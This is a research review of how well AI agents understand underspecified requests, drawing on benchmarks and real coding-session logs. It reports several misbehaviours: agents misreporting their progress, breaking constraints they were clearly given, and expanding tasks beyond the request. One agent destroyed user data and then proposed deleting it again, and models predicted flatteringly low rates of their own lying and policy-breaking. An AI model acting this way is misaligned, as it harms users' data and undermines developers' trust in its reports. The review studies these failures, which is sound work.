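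Each project began with an incomplete request. The agent questioned a simulated client, a language model that had the full requirements, until it was ready to start. The experimenters then made two copies of the agent with the same information. One copy built the software. The other answered about five questions on what the client wanted, and a language model graded each answer as correct, partial or incorrect. Every question had matching tests for the same requirement, so Li, Wang and colleagues could compare 512 explanations with 512 results for each of nine models. Four of them are shown here, with figures worked out from the published results:

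| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed after a correct answer | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| Tests passed after a partial answer | 87% | 82% | 83% | 81% |
| Tests passed after an incorrect answer | 68% | 55% | 34% | 42% |
| Share of failed requirements explained correctly | 68% | 51% | 36% | 33% |

A wrong explanation is a useful warning, especially from weaker models, but a correct one is less reassuring than it seems. GPT-6 Astra gave only 19 incorrect explanations out of 512, so most of its failures must have been on requirements it explained correctly or partially. Using the three grades (correct, partially correct and incorrect) to predict which requirements pass gives an AUROC of 0.56 for Astra and 0.72 for GLM-5.3, where 0.5 is chance. As agents get better at explaining what the client wants, checking their explanations will catch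 a smaller share of the remaining failures.

In one project, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should return an empty result. But its code converted every input to a list before checking it, a step the explanation didn't mention. This turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so the error never appeared.

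Small gaps like this add up over a project. When Luna received the complete requirements at the start, it scored 93% on the questions and met 93% of the requirements, but only 75 of the 100 projects passed every test. That is close to the result expected if Luna had an independent 93% chance of meeting each of a project's five requirements, in which case about 70% of projects would pass.

The study probably makes explanations look somewhat more complete than they would be in practice, because each question named its topic. An agent restating a task in its own words might leave out a requirement altogether. One copy explained the task and another built the software, so some mismatches may reflect chance differences between two runs. Some requirements may also be harder both to explain and to build, in which case correcting the explanation might not fix the code.

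Misunderstanding seems to cause a larger share of failures when the agent has nobody to ask. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 163 coding tasks with the original, often incomplete requests, and traced each failed run to the stage where it mainly went wrong. The agents solved 31.5% of tasks on average. In 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of the failures, the main problem was working out the requirements or planning the change. But Zhou and colleagues inferred this from the runs and didn't ask the agents to explain the task, so we can't tell how many of those agents would have described it correctly.

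### Doing something without being able to say it

Partial explanations often came with working code. Luna passed the tests for 81% of the requirements it explained only partially. One explanation left out what should happen when a search filter matches nothing, but Luna's program handled it correctly. A user who rejected every task with an incomplete explanation would have turned down a lot of working code.

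The gap can be much wider for habits that a model picks up in training, because the rule may not appear anywhere in the conversation. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to avoid five ingredients: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes with those ingredients replaced. Another learned by reinforcement, with a higher reward for each banned ingredient it left out. The ban never appeared in the training prompts.

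| | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five ingredients when listing its own | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Named at least one when listing a traditional chef's | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Both trained versions followed the ban about 90% of the time but almost never listed the ingredients it covered. The second row suggests that the model had mostly learned to avoid writing "garlic", even when describing someone else's cooking, rather than learning "I don't cook with garlic". That would make it hard for the model to name garlic as something it avoids. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients didn't help.

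The drop from 0.48 is less meaningful than it looks because the untrained model had no ban to report, so its score reflects ingredients it happened to name. A perfect score of 5 is a better comparison, and both trained versions scored close to zero. The test also used one small model and an unusual kind of rule, so the result may not apply to large agents or to rules written in a prompt. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found a more encouraging result when it compared models' implicit knowledge of grammar with what they could state when asked. In the languages with the most training data, the gap shrank from 23 percentage points in the smallest models to 4 in the largest.

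### Descriptions of the agent itself

Agents also say how they will work, such as "I'll check with you before I change the database." These statements are predictions about their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such predictions are specific to the model that makes them. They measured how nine models behaved in nine sets of tests, including tests of lying under pressure, breaking company policies and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Then they asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations.

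When the model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behavior had a correlation of 0.04 with what it did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but its answers about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behavior just as well, at 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about itself with every model's behavior. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with that of the other models.

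Self-descriptions showed no consistent advantage, even in tests where the models behaved very differently from one another. In some other tests the models behaved nearly alike, so the lack of an advantage there is unsurprising. For long agentic tasks, the models had only the opening situation to go on, which made prediction hard for anyone. Larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not detectably more accurate about themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

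Models did, however, predict rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. So an agent's promise to ask before doing something risky is probably a flattering guess about what AI agents do. When an agent explains a requirement, by contrast, it can read the answer in its conversation with the user.

### Asking the model or reading its internal state

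If a model's statements are unreliable, its internal state might predict its behavior better. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it reads and writes. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the model's behavior from those numbers. Two recent studies compared probes with what the models said and got opposite results.

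In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the word that matched each one. They tested which signals predicted that a model would fail to produce the word in any of 21 attempts. Before trying, each model rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it could pick the word out of four options. These ratings predicted failure no better than chance, while probes on the models' hidden states did better. The best predictors were how much a model's answers varied over 20 attempts and the probability it assigned to its own answer being correct.

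In Agarwal's recipe experiment, the model's answer to "what ingredients would you personally use?" predicted whether it would leave out a given ingredient more accurately than the best probe did (87.8% versus 83.8%). Always guessing each ingredient's usual outcome, regardless of the dish, would have scored 77.4%.

The difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. Listing ingredients is a short version of writing a recipe, so the model gave a sample of the behavior. Xia and colleagues asked for a judgment about the ability to recognize a word, which isn't quite the same as producing it. If so, a developer would learn more by asking an agent what its page links will do when a search has no results than by asking how well it understands the task. But nobody has compared both kinds of question with a probe in the same experiment.

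A probe can also predict failures by detecting features of the task, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents its own coming failure. Xia and colleagues could predict a model's failures better from how often the other five models failed on the same word than from its hidden states, so the probe may mostly have detected hard words. Agarwal's probe may likewise have detected the type of dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe wouldn't contain soy sauce anyway. Neither study tested agents on long tasks. Developers usually can't read a commercial agent's hidden states, but they can run the same request several times and see whether the answers agree.

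## How often do agents misread requests or ask questions in real use?

In logs of real coding work, developers visibly correct a misreading of their request roughly one to four times per hundred messages they send. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks a question in about 3% of turns by one count, and in about 16% of turns on the most complex tasks by another. Neither count measures how many requests needed a question.

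### What developers complain about

The largest source on misreadings is the study by Tang and colleagues that supplied the pagination example. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor, and others used a command-line agent such as Claude Code, which runs in a terminal and tends to get larger tasks.

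Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded 29,896 possible breakdowns, with quotations. In a second pass, it rejected 46% of these, either because the developer hadn't really complained or because the claim depended on something outside the log, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a random 200 of the remaining breakdowns and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and rated the method's coverage at 1.77 out of 2, so it seems to have missed few of the visible complaints.

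| What the agent did | Share of episodes | A common cause, with its share of those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38% | Didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received (74%) |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Underspecified request (44%) |
| Misreported its own progress | 23% | Impossible to tell from the log (48%) |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Impossible to tell from the log (50%) |
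| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Acted before looking at enough of it (41%) |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Expanded the scope of the task (67%) |

Malformed commands occurred in 3% of episodes. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

These are shares of complaints, so they don't directly show how often agents misread requests. Multiplying them by the number of episodes per message gives a rough rate. Editor sessions had 13.2 episodes per 100 developer messages, and 28% of those episodes involved misread intent, or about 3.7 visible misreadings per 100 messages. Command-line sessions had 5.1 episodes per 100 messages, and 24% involved misread intent, or about 1.2 visible misreadings per 100 messages. The true rates are almost certainly higher, because these figures leave out misreadings that nobody mentioned.

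An agent can also misread a request that doesn't seem to be missing any information. In one session, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides. The developer then had to explain that the whole presentation should be in landscape. The agent could have just answered the developer's question, without asking for clarification.

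### Failures after a clear instruction

Only about 12% of all episodes (44% of 27%) are misreadings that trace to an underspecified request. In more than twice as many, about 28%, the agent broke a constraint it had clearly been given. For example, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. A clarifying question at the start wouldn't obviously have prevented these failures, since the developers had already said what they wanted. Similarly, in the experiments on lasting rules, models could usually restate a rule correctly right after breaking it.

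False progress reports are often a separate problem from misunderstanding. One developer asked an agent to re-check a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it. The agent may have understood the request to check and still not checked enough.

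The split between comprehension failures and other failures is less certain than the percentages suggest. GPT-5.4 also assigned the causes, and its answers matched human experts' answers in 72% of 100 sampled episodes. Two experts working independently gave the same cause only 65% of the time. The label "clearly received" was also the default when an instruction existed and no more specific cause fit.

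One published example shows how hard it can be to tell a failure to follow a clear instruction from a missing constraint. A developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud settings in a way that destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. GPT-5.4 labelled the whole episode a failure to follow a clear instruction. But according to the description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. That makes the proposed second deletion harder to excuse than the first, which looks more like the result of a missing constraint.

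Most episodes were much less serious than this. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust, and the agent did damage that was hard to reverse in just 11 episodes. Tang and colleagues also report that, among episodes with a fix visible in the log, 91% were fixed after the developer pushed back and 3% were fixed by the agent correcting itself. We can infer little from these figures about how often agents catch their own mistakes, because if an agent notices a misreading before the developer does, the developer has nothing to object to and the episode usually won't be in the data.

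### Fewer complaints, and the ones nobody writes down

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by roughly 0.8 per 100 developer messages each month, or about 12 per 100 in total on the fitted trend. Two likely reasons are that agents improved and that command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, became more common. A complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the rate by about 8 per 100 even if no agent improved.

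Within this shrinking total, the shares of broken constraints and false progress reports grew, while those of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell. Because the total fell, agents did not necessarily break constraints more often than before. The rise in the share of broken constraints was statistically significant in editors and on the command line separately. The share of false reports also rose in both, but not significantly, and the share of misread intent didn't change significantly in either.

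The study's biggest limit is that it misses misreadings developers don't complain about. A developer who sees infinite scroll instead of page links may delete the code and write the links, or give up and close the session, without leaving a complaint in the log. A developer who doesn't notice the misreading won't complain either.

These gaps probably distort each problem's share of the total as well as lowering the total. Tang and colleagues expect developers to object when an agent ignores an instruction, but to fix a small coding mistake themselves without mentioning it. If so, broken constraints look more common relative to faulty code than they are. The direction of the bias is less clear for misread intent, because a large misreading forces the developer to explain the task again, while a small one may be quicker to fix by hand.

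### Questions, interruptions and pushback

Agents could avoid some misreadings by asking first. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do, using sessions from open-source developers who installed a logging tool made by Entire and let it publish their logs. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of the sessions they analysed from an earlier version, so the two studies aren't independent.

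Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, whether people wrote all the committed code in a session, the agent wrote virtually all of it, or the two shared the work. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one prompt. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. All three rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

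The 46% measures how often users pushed back, which is different from an error rate. It includes reports that the code doesn't work, which a question about intent often couldn't have prevented. It also includes users who changed their minds, such as someone who writes "actually, let's do X instead", even if the agent did exactly what they first asked for. The model that labelled the prompts also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on whether a prompt was pushback in 79% of a sample of 100.

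Tang and colleagues found only 5.1 episodes per 100 messages in their command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. Their filter was much stricter, and they could count several complaints about the same problem as one episode. The rate at which developers have good reason to object is probably between the two figures.

Interruptions also happen for different reasons. In one of the published sessions, a user asked for an update to a README file (a project's introductory notes), and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, so the original wording was apparently fine. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although presenting plans makes up only 0.1% of its tool calls. At that point the user can see how the agent interpreted the task and can redirect it before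 it changes any code.

### Why do two studies of Claude Code disagree?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on about 500,000 interactive sessions of the company's own Claude Code, reports that Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software company's summary of the research.

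| | Baumann and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Turns with a clarification stop | 3.0–3.2% | 16.4% on the most complex tasks |
| Turns the user interrupted | 3.5–5.2% | 7.1% on the most complex tasks |
| Median length of a turn | About 20 seconds | About 45 seconds |

Baumann and colleagues remark on how much lower their question rate is, but don't explain it. Four differences between the studies could matter.

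**The mix of tasks** explains a good part of the gap between 16.4% and 3%. The 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks, while the 3% is SWE-chat's average over all tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the rate on the simplest must be below 8.2%. SWE-chat also includes many prompts that leave little to ask about, such as requests to commit finished code. Its agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted them to write code, and in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests. Even 6.8% is less than half of 16.4%, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain the whole gap.

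**The definition of a stop.** Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why it stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

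Only the third of these is plainly about an underspecified request. The choice between approaches sometimes is too. "Numbered pages or infinite scroll?" is a question about what the user wants, but a choice between two ways to store the same data may not be.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate a stop with AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a set of options. If they count only uses of this tool, they miss every question that Claude types as ordinary text, such as "Could you run this and paste the output?" The numbers are consistent with this explanation. The whole dataset contains 8,601 uses of the tool, or about 3.8 per 100 prompts, which is close to the rate they report. And if the tool mainly captures choices between approaches, the comparable figure from Anthropic would be about 5.7% (35% of 16.4%) instead of 16.4%. This estimate is rough because the 35% comes from tasks of all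 kinds.

Anthropic's study and SWE-chat both count turns, but they seem to divide the work differently. In Anthropic's study, a turn ends when Claude asks a question. In SWE-chat, the agent can use the question tool, get an answer and continue within the same turn. Suppose a user makes 100 requests and the agent uses the tool once in 16 of them. SWE-chat would count 16 questions in 100 turns, or 16%. Anthropic would count 16 in 116, or about 14%, because each question starts a new turn. This difference would lower Anthropic's rate, so it can't explain why that rate is higher than SWE-chat's.

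The SWE-chat developers work on public projects and chose to publish their logs. There are only 589 of them, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project, so a few people's habits strongly affect the results. If a user abandons all of the agent's work, the session never reaches the dataset. Anthropic's sample is much broader, and it shows that habits change with experience. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The SWE-chat developers interrupted less than that, perhaps because their turns were shorter and gave them less time to step in.

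The definition of a stop is probably the most important of these after task mix. Interruption rates differ between the studies by a factor of about two at most, while question rates differ by a factor of five. If the SWE-chat tasks were shorter and easier, both rates should fall, because users would have less to interrupt and Claude would have less to ask about. An undercount of questions would lower only the question rate. SWE-chat is public, so someone could check for an undercount by searching its sessions for questions in ordinary text.

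Claude asks more questions as tasks become more complex, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. It adds that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the numbers. Baumann and colleagues compare the 3% with the frequent pushback and suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance.

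The data fit both readings. Claude could ask more on hard tasks and still miss most of the requests that need a question. It could also ask on only 3% of turns and miss very few, if most turns are as simple as "commit this". To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which requests lacked necessary information, and real logs don't record that. Researchers can know it in experiments where they deliberately remove information from requests.

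### Other products and other kinds of work

Comparable question rates for other products are hard to find. SWE-chat covers eight widely used coding agents but reports stops only for Claude Code, to match Anthropic's study. Tang and colleagues include Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex but don't compare how often they ask questions. Claude Code's rate may not hold even for the same Claude model in another product, because the harness can affect the number of questions more than the model does.

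Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, classifies 13% of them as mainly data analysis or writing rather than programming. It doesn't report how often Claude asked questions, but it estimates that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work. That leaves about 30% of the planning decisions to Claude. Some of these were presumably assumptions Claude didn't mention, but the user may have seen and accepted others.

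Outside coding, the best evidence comes from ordinary chatbot conversations, which often involve no long task. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a Stanford study of roughly 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers found that friction, including unclear requests and requests that Claude misunderstood, was common but often productive, because seeing a wrong attempt pushed people to work out what they wanted. Some corrections are therefore a normal part of the work, at least when an attempt takes seconds, but much more time is lost when an agent spends an hour on the wrong version first.

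The Stanford findings don't include a rate of misunderstandings to compare with the coding figures, and such a rate would need careful checking. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model will name a problem in every conversation if the question gives it no way to answer "none". Even with instructions to record only well-supported breakdowns, GPT-5.4's first pass through the coding sessions produced almost as many false alarms as episodes that were confirmed by the second pass.

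## Can agents tell when a request is underspecified?

Some agents can, but usually only when something leads them to check. When researchers remove information from requests, most agents start work without asking unless the prompt invites questions. When it does, the best models ask about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones, while others ask about nearly every request or almost none.

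### Three reasons for silence

Suppose an agent builds infinite scroll for the developer who wanted page links, and never asks which one to build. Its silence could have any of three causes:

- **It didn't notice the gap.** The agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scroll and never considered page links.
- **It noticed and assumed silently.** The agent considered both designs, picked one, and didn't mention the choice.
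- **It noticed but couldn't ask.** The harness had no way to put a question to the developer, or the prompt told the agent not to interrupt.

The developer gets the same result whether an agent misses a gap in the request or notices it but has no way to ask, but the remedies differ. The first agent needs better detection, and the second needs a tool for asking questions. Lacking that tool doesn't excuse the second agent from disclosing what it assumed. It could still finish with "I built infinite scroll, so tell me if you wanted page links."

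To tell these causes apart, an experiment has to give the agent a way to ask questions. Besides counting those questions, it has to look for other signs that the agent noticed the request was underspecified, such as what the agent writes in its reasoning before it acts.

### Shortened software issues

The most detailed experiment on coding agents is *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had already judged to be clear enough to solve. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each issue that described the general problem but left out the details an agent would need. Six models then worked in three settings:

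- **Full.** The agent got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden.** The agent got only the short version, and the prompt didn't mention questions.
- **Interaction.** The agent got the short version and could question a simulated user, a second language model that had the original issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change.

In the Hidden setting, the agents went ahead without asking. Any of the three causes could explain that, since nobody had told them they could ask.

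In a separate detection experiment, each agent received either the full or the short version of an issue, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear. The moderate prompt told it to check carefully for missing details and skip questions only if it was sure. The strong prompt said that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter. An agent that always asks or never asks scores about 50%.

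| | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, strong | Asked about short issues (strong) | Asked about full issues (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 94% | 93% |
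| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked about almost every issue and Qwen never asked, so neither model's behavior helped distinguish complete issues from incomplete ones. Between the neutral and strong prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 increased its questions from about 56% of short issues to 82%, while its needless questions fell from 8% of full issues to 3%. If it had simply become more willing to ask, its needless questions would have increased too, as Sonnet 3.5's did.

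The same encouragement made Deepseek ask less, so a prompt that works for one model may have the opposite effect on another. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would have counted as not asking.

### What good questions look like

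To test whether agents could use answers, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required them to ask questions in the Interaction setting. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that the user was holding back details, so this part of the study doesn't test whether agents can detect missing information. All six models solved significantly more issues than in the Hidden setting, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full-setting success rate, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek reached 59%, and Llama reached 54%.

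Agents also solved some issues without asking anything, so those figures don't show that questions recovered 89% of what Sonnet 4 had lost. In one shortened issue, about how software should interpret two-digit years, Qwen correctly concluded from its knowledge of internet standards that the existing cutoff was wrong, and changed it.

Some of the models' questions drew out much more information than others. On an issue about a method that failed on a certain kind of input, Sonnet 3.5 asked which method, and the simulated user named it. On another issue, Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds and learned nothing. Deepseek often asked about code details that a user wouldn't know.

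The Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking questions. They could then skip questions the code already answered and ask what the software should do, which only the user could tell them. Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions per issue and Qwen asked 6.0, but they obtained similar amounts of new information. Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 and Qwen 0.179 on a measure that compares numerical representations of what the agent knew before and after the answers. In 19% of issues, Qwen got the names of the files to change from the user, then tended to search the code for them anyway.

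This comparison is a little unfair to Qwen. Qwen kept skipping the questions, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave it an extra step in which it could only ask, which left it no chance to explore first. Deepseek didn't have that step, so comparing its 4.6 questions with Sonnet 3.5's 3.8 probably gives a better idea of how many questions exploring saves.

### Noticing without saying so

An agent that stayed silent in the detection experiment may still have noticed that details were missing. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by examining agents' reasoning and final answers. In its data science tasks, an agent trains a model on a table of data to make predictions. Five agents did the original tasks and versions with missing information.

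In 51 tasks, the request didn't make clear what to predict. In one original task, the agent has to forecast bike rentals from data with a column called "count". The altered version renames that column "val_1", adds an invented column "val_2" with the same spread of values, and changes the instruction to "predict value". In another 61 tasks, the request didn't make clear how the predictions would be scored, which matters because one scoring rule may reward well-judged probabilities and another may need plain yes-or-no answers.

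When the agents could not ask questions, they predicted the wrong target in 39% to 63% of the tasks where the target was unclear. Guessing at random between two plausible columns would be wrong half the time, so these rates are mainly evidence that the tasks were ambiguous. The agents failed by not telling the user that they had chosen a target. On the bike task, Gemini 3 Flash decided that the two columns were two types of rental and added them together, although "val_1" was already the total.

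Stoisser and colleagues also ran the tasks with agents allowed to ask one question before starting. The table shows how often agents asked a question under a cautious prompt. This prompt told them to ask only if they couldn't solve the task with the information they had, and that needless questions would count against them.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
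|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unclear target** | | | | | |
| Reasoning explicitly mentioned the gap | 42% | 64% | 30% | 0% | 2% |
| Final answer named the agent's choice | 56% | 75% | 69% | 50% | 12% |
| Final answer invited the user to change it | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asked, when allowed to | 94% | 96% | 33% | 51% | 67% |
| Asked about the complete version | 0% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| **Unclear scoring** | | | | | |
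| Reasoning explicitly mentioned the gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asked, when allowed to | 70% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Asked about the complete version | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the unclear target in 64% of its runs but never invited the user to correct its choice. It couldn't ask for clarification, but it could have included that invitation in its answer. It named the column it had used in 75% of its answers, so a careful user might have caught the mistake. But a user who doesn't know there were two candidate columns has little reason to check.

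No agent's reasoning on the scoring tasks explicitly mentioned that the scoring was unclear. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro could ask a question, it asked one on 70% of the tasks with unclear scoring and on none of the complete ones. Either the chance to ask made it look for gaps, or it had noticed them before without writing anything down. In both cases, the lack of any mention in its earlier reasoning did not show that it could not detect them.

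Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. GPT-5.4's results on the scoring tasks support this. With a prompt that simply allowed a question, it asked about all the ambiguous tasks and 87% of the complete ones, and with the cautious prompt it never asked. The conclusion seems too harsh for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which caught most gaps of both kinds under the cautious prompt and asked no needless questions. Agents may also have sometimes stayed silent because they took the cautious prompt literally. An agent can complete a task without knowing how it will be scored, so on a literal reading it had no reason to ask.

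Chatbots show a similar difference between spotting ambiguity and acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 trivia-style questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they only had to answer, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. But many models also called clear questions ambiguous. And a model that finds ambiguity when told to look for it may not notice it otherwise.

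*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) provides clearer evidence that agents notice gaps and carry on regardless. It replaced the task with an unreadable placeholder and gave agents an explicit option to ask what the task was. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing but took an action anyway.

### Does a way to ask solve the problem?

Agents can fail at underspecified tasks even when they have a way to ask questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 150 coding tasks and 150 database queries, each with three to five gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing. Four leading models of the time solved 67% to 91% of the tasks when they had all the information, and almost none without it. When they had to ask for the missing information using a question tool, they solved 1% to 9% of the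 coding tasks and 5% to 39% of the database tasks.

The scores are low partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. But the agents also asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps on coding tasks. On database tasks, the range was 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A tool can help much more when the obstacle is harder to overlook. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents blocked by their environment, for example by a read-only folder. Giving them a tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, although one model rarely used the tool.

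Some gaps also become visible only after the work starts. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race, and the agent discovers that "quick" is undefined only when it looks for a definition. When Trinh and colleagues took away Opus 4.6's access to the database and its documentation, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. So an agent that starts without asking a question hasn't necessarily missed anything yet, but it needs to keep checking for gaps as it works.

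### Search agents that keep searching

Agents that answer questions by searching the web can also run into ambiguity partway through a task. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench from 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities. One question refers to a northern city that is among the top three for beer festivals, which could be Munich if the ranking covers the world or Harbin if it covers China. At each step the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. If it assumes the wrong city, its later steps will be about that city too.

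The neutral prompt gave no hint that the questions might be ambiguous, while the guided prompt told agents to watch for ambiguity. For the ten models with results on both, the guided prompt raised the average detection score from 45% to 65%. This F1 score combines the share of ambiguities the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were needed. Correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the guided prompt but got slightly fewer final answers right.

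A model that rarely asks questions can still ask good ones. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, and 95% of them were about the right thing. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 79% of its questions were about the right thing. Qwen's 95% is based on very few questions, and the model may have asked only where the ambiguity was obvious.

Nine models all reached the same 146 ambiguous steps, so Tao and colleagues could compare what the agents did there:

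| What the agent did | Average share of steps it got right |
|---|---|
| Answered after at most three searches, without asking | 56.5% |
| Searched more than three times, without asking | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues suggest that agents which searched repeatedly had often seen several candidates, were unsure which one was meant, and did not ask. If so, those agents made a silent assumption. But an agent may also search more because a step is hard or the results are poor, so a long search is only weak evidence that it noticed the ambiguity.

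Agents were generally better at detecting false statements in a question than at noticing missing criteria or names with several matches. A false statement tends to conflict with the search results; for example, a search for an invented nickname for the Netherlands finds nothing. But a search for beer festival rankings finds a good answer for Munich, without revealing that the question is underspecified.

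### Research agents that state assumptions

Research agents search for sources and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed three kinds of information from requests to three such agents: the scope (such as a period or place), technical terms, and preferences about the answer. They sorted each response by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no awareness of the gap. The table gives the range of results across three sets of questions when all the applicable information was removed.

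| | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The reports became less useful but looked no less reliable. Scores for covering what the user wanted fell by 26% to 65%, while the share of citations that supported the reports' claims didn't change significantly. When a request about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

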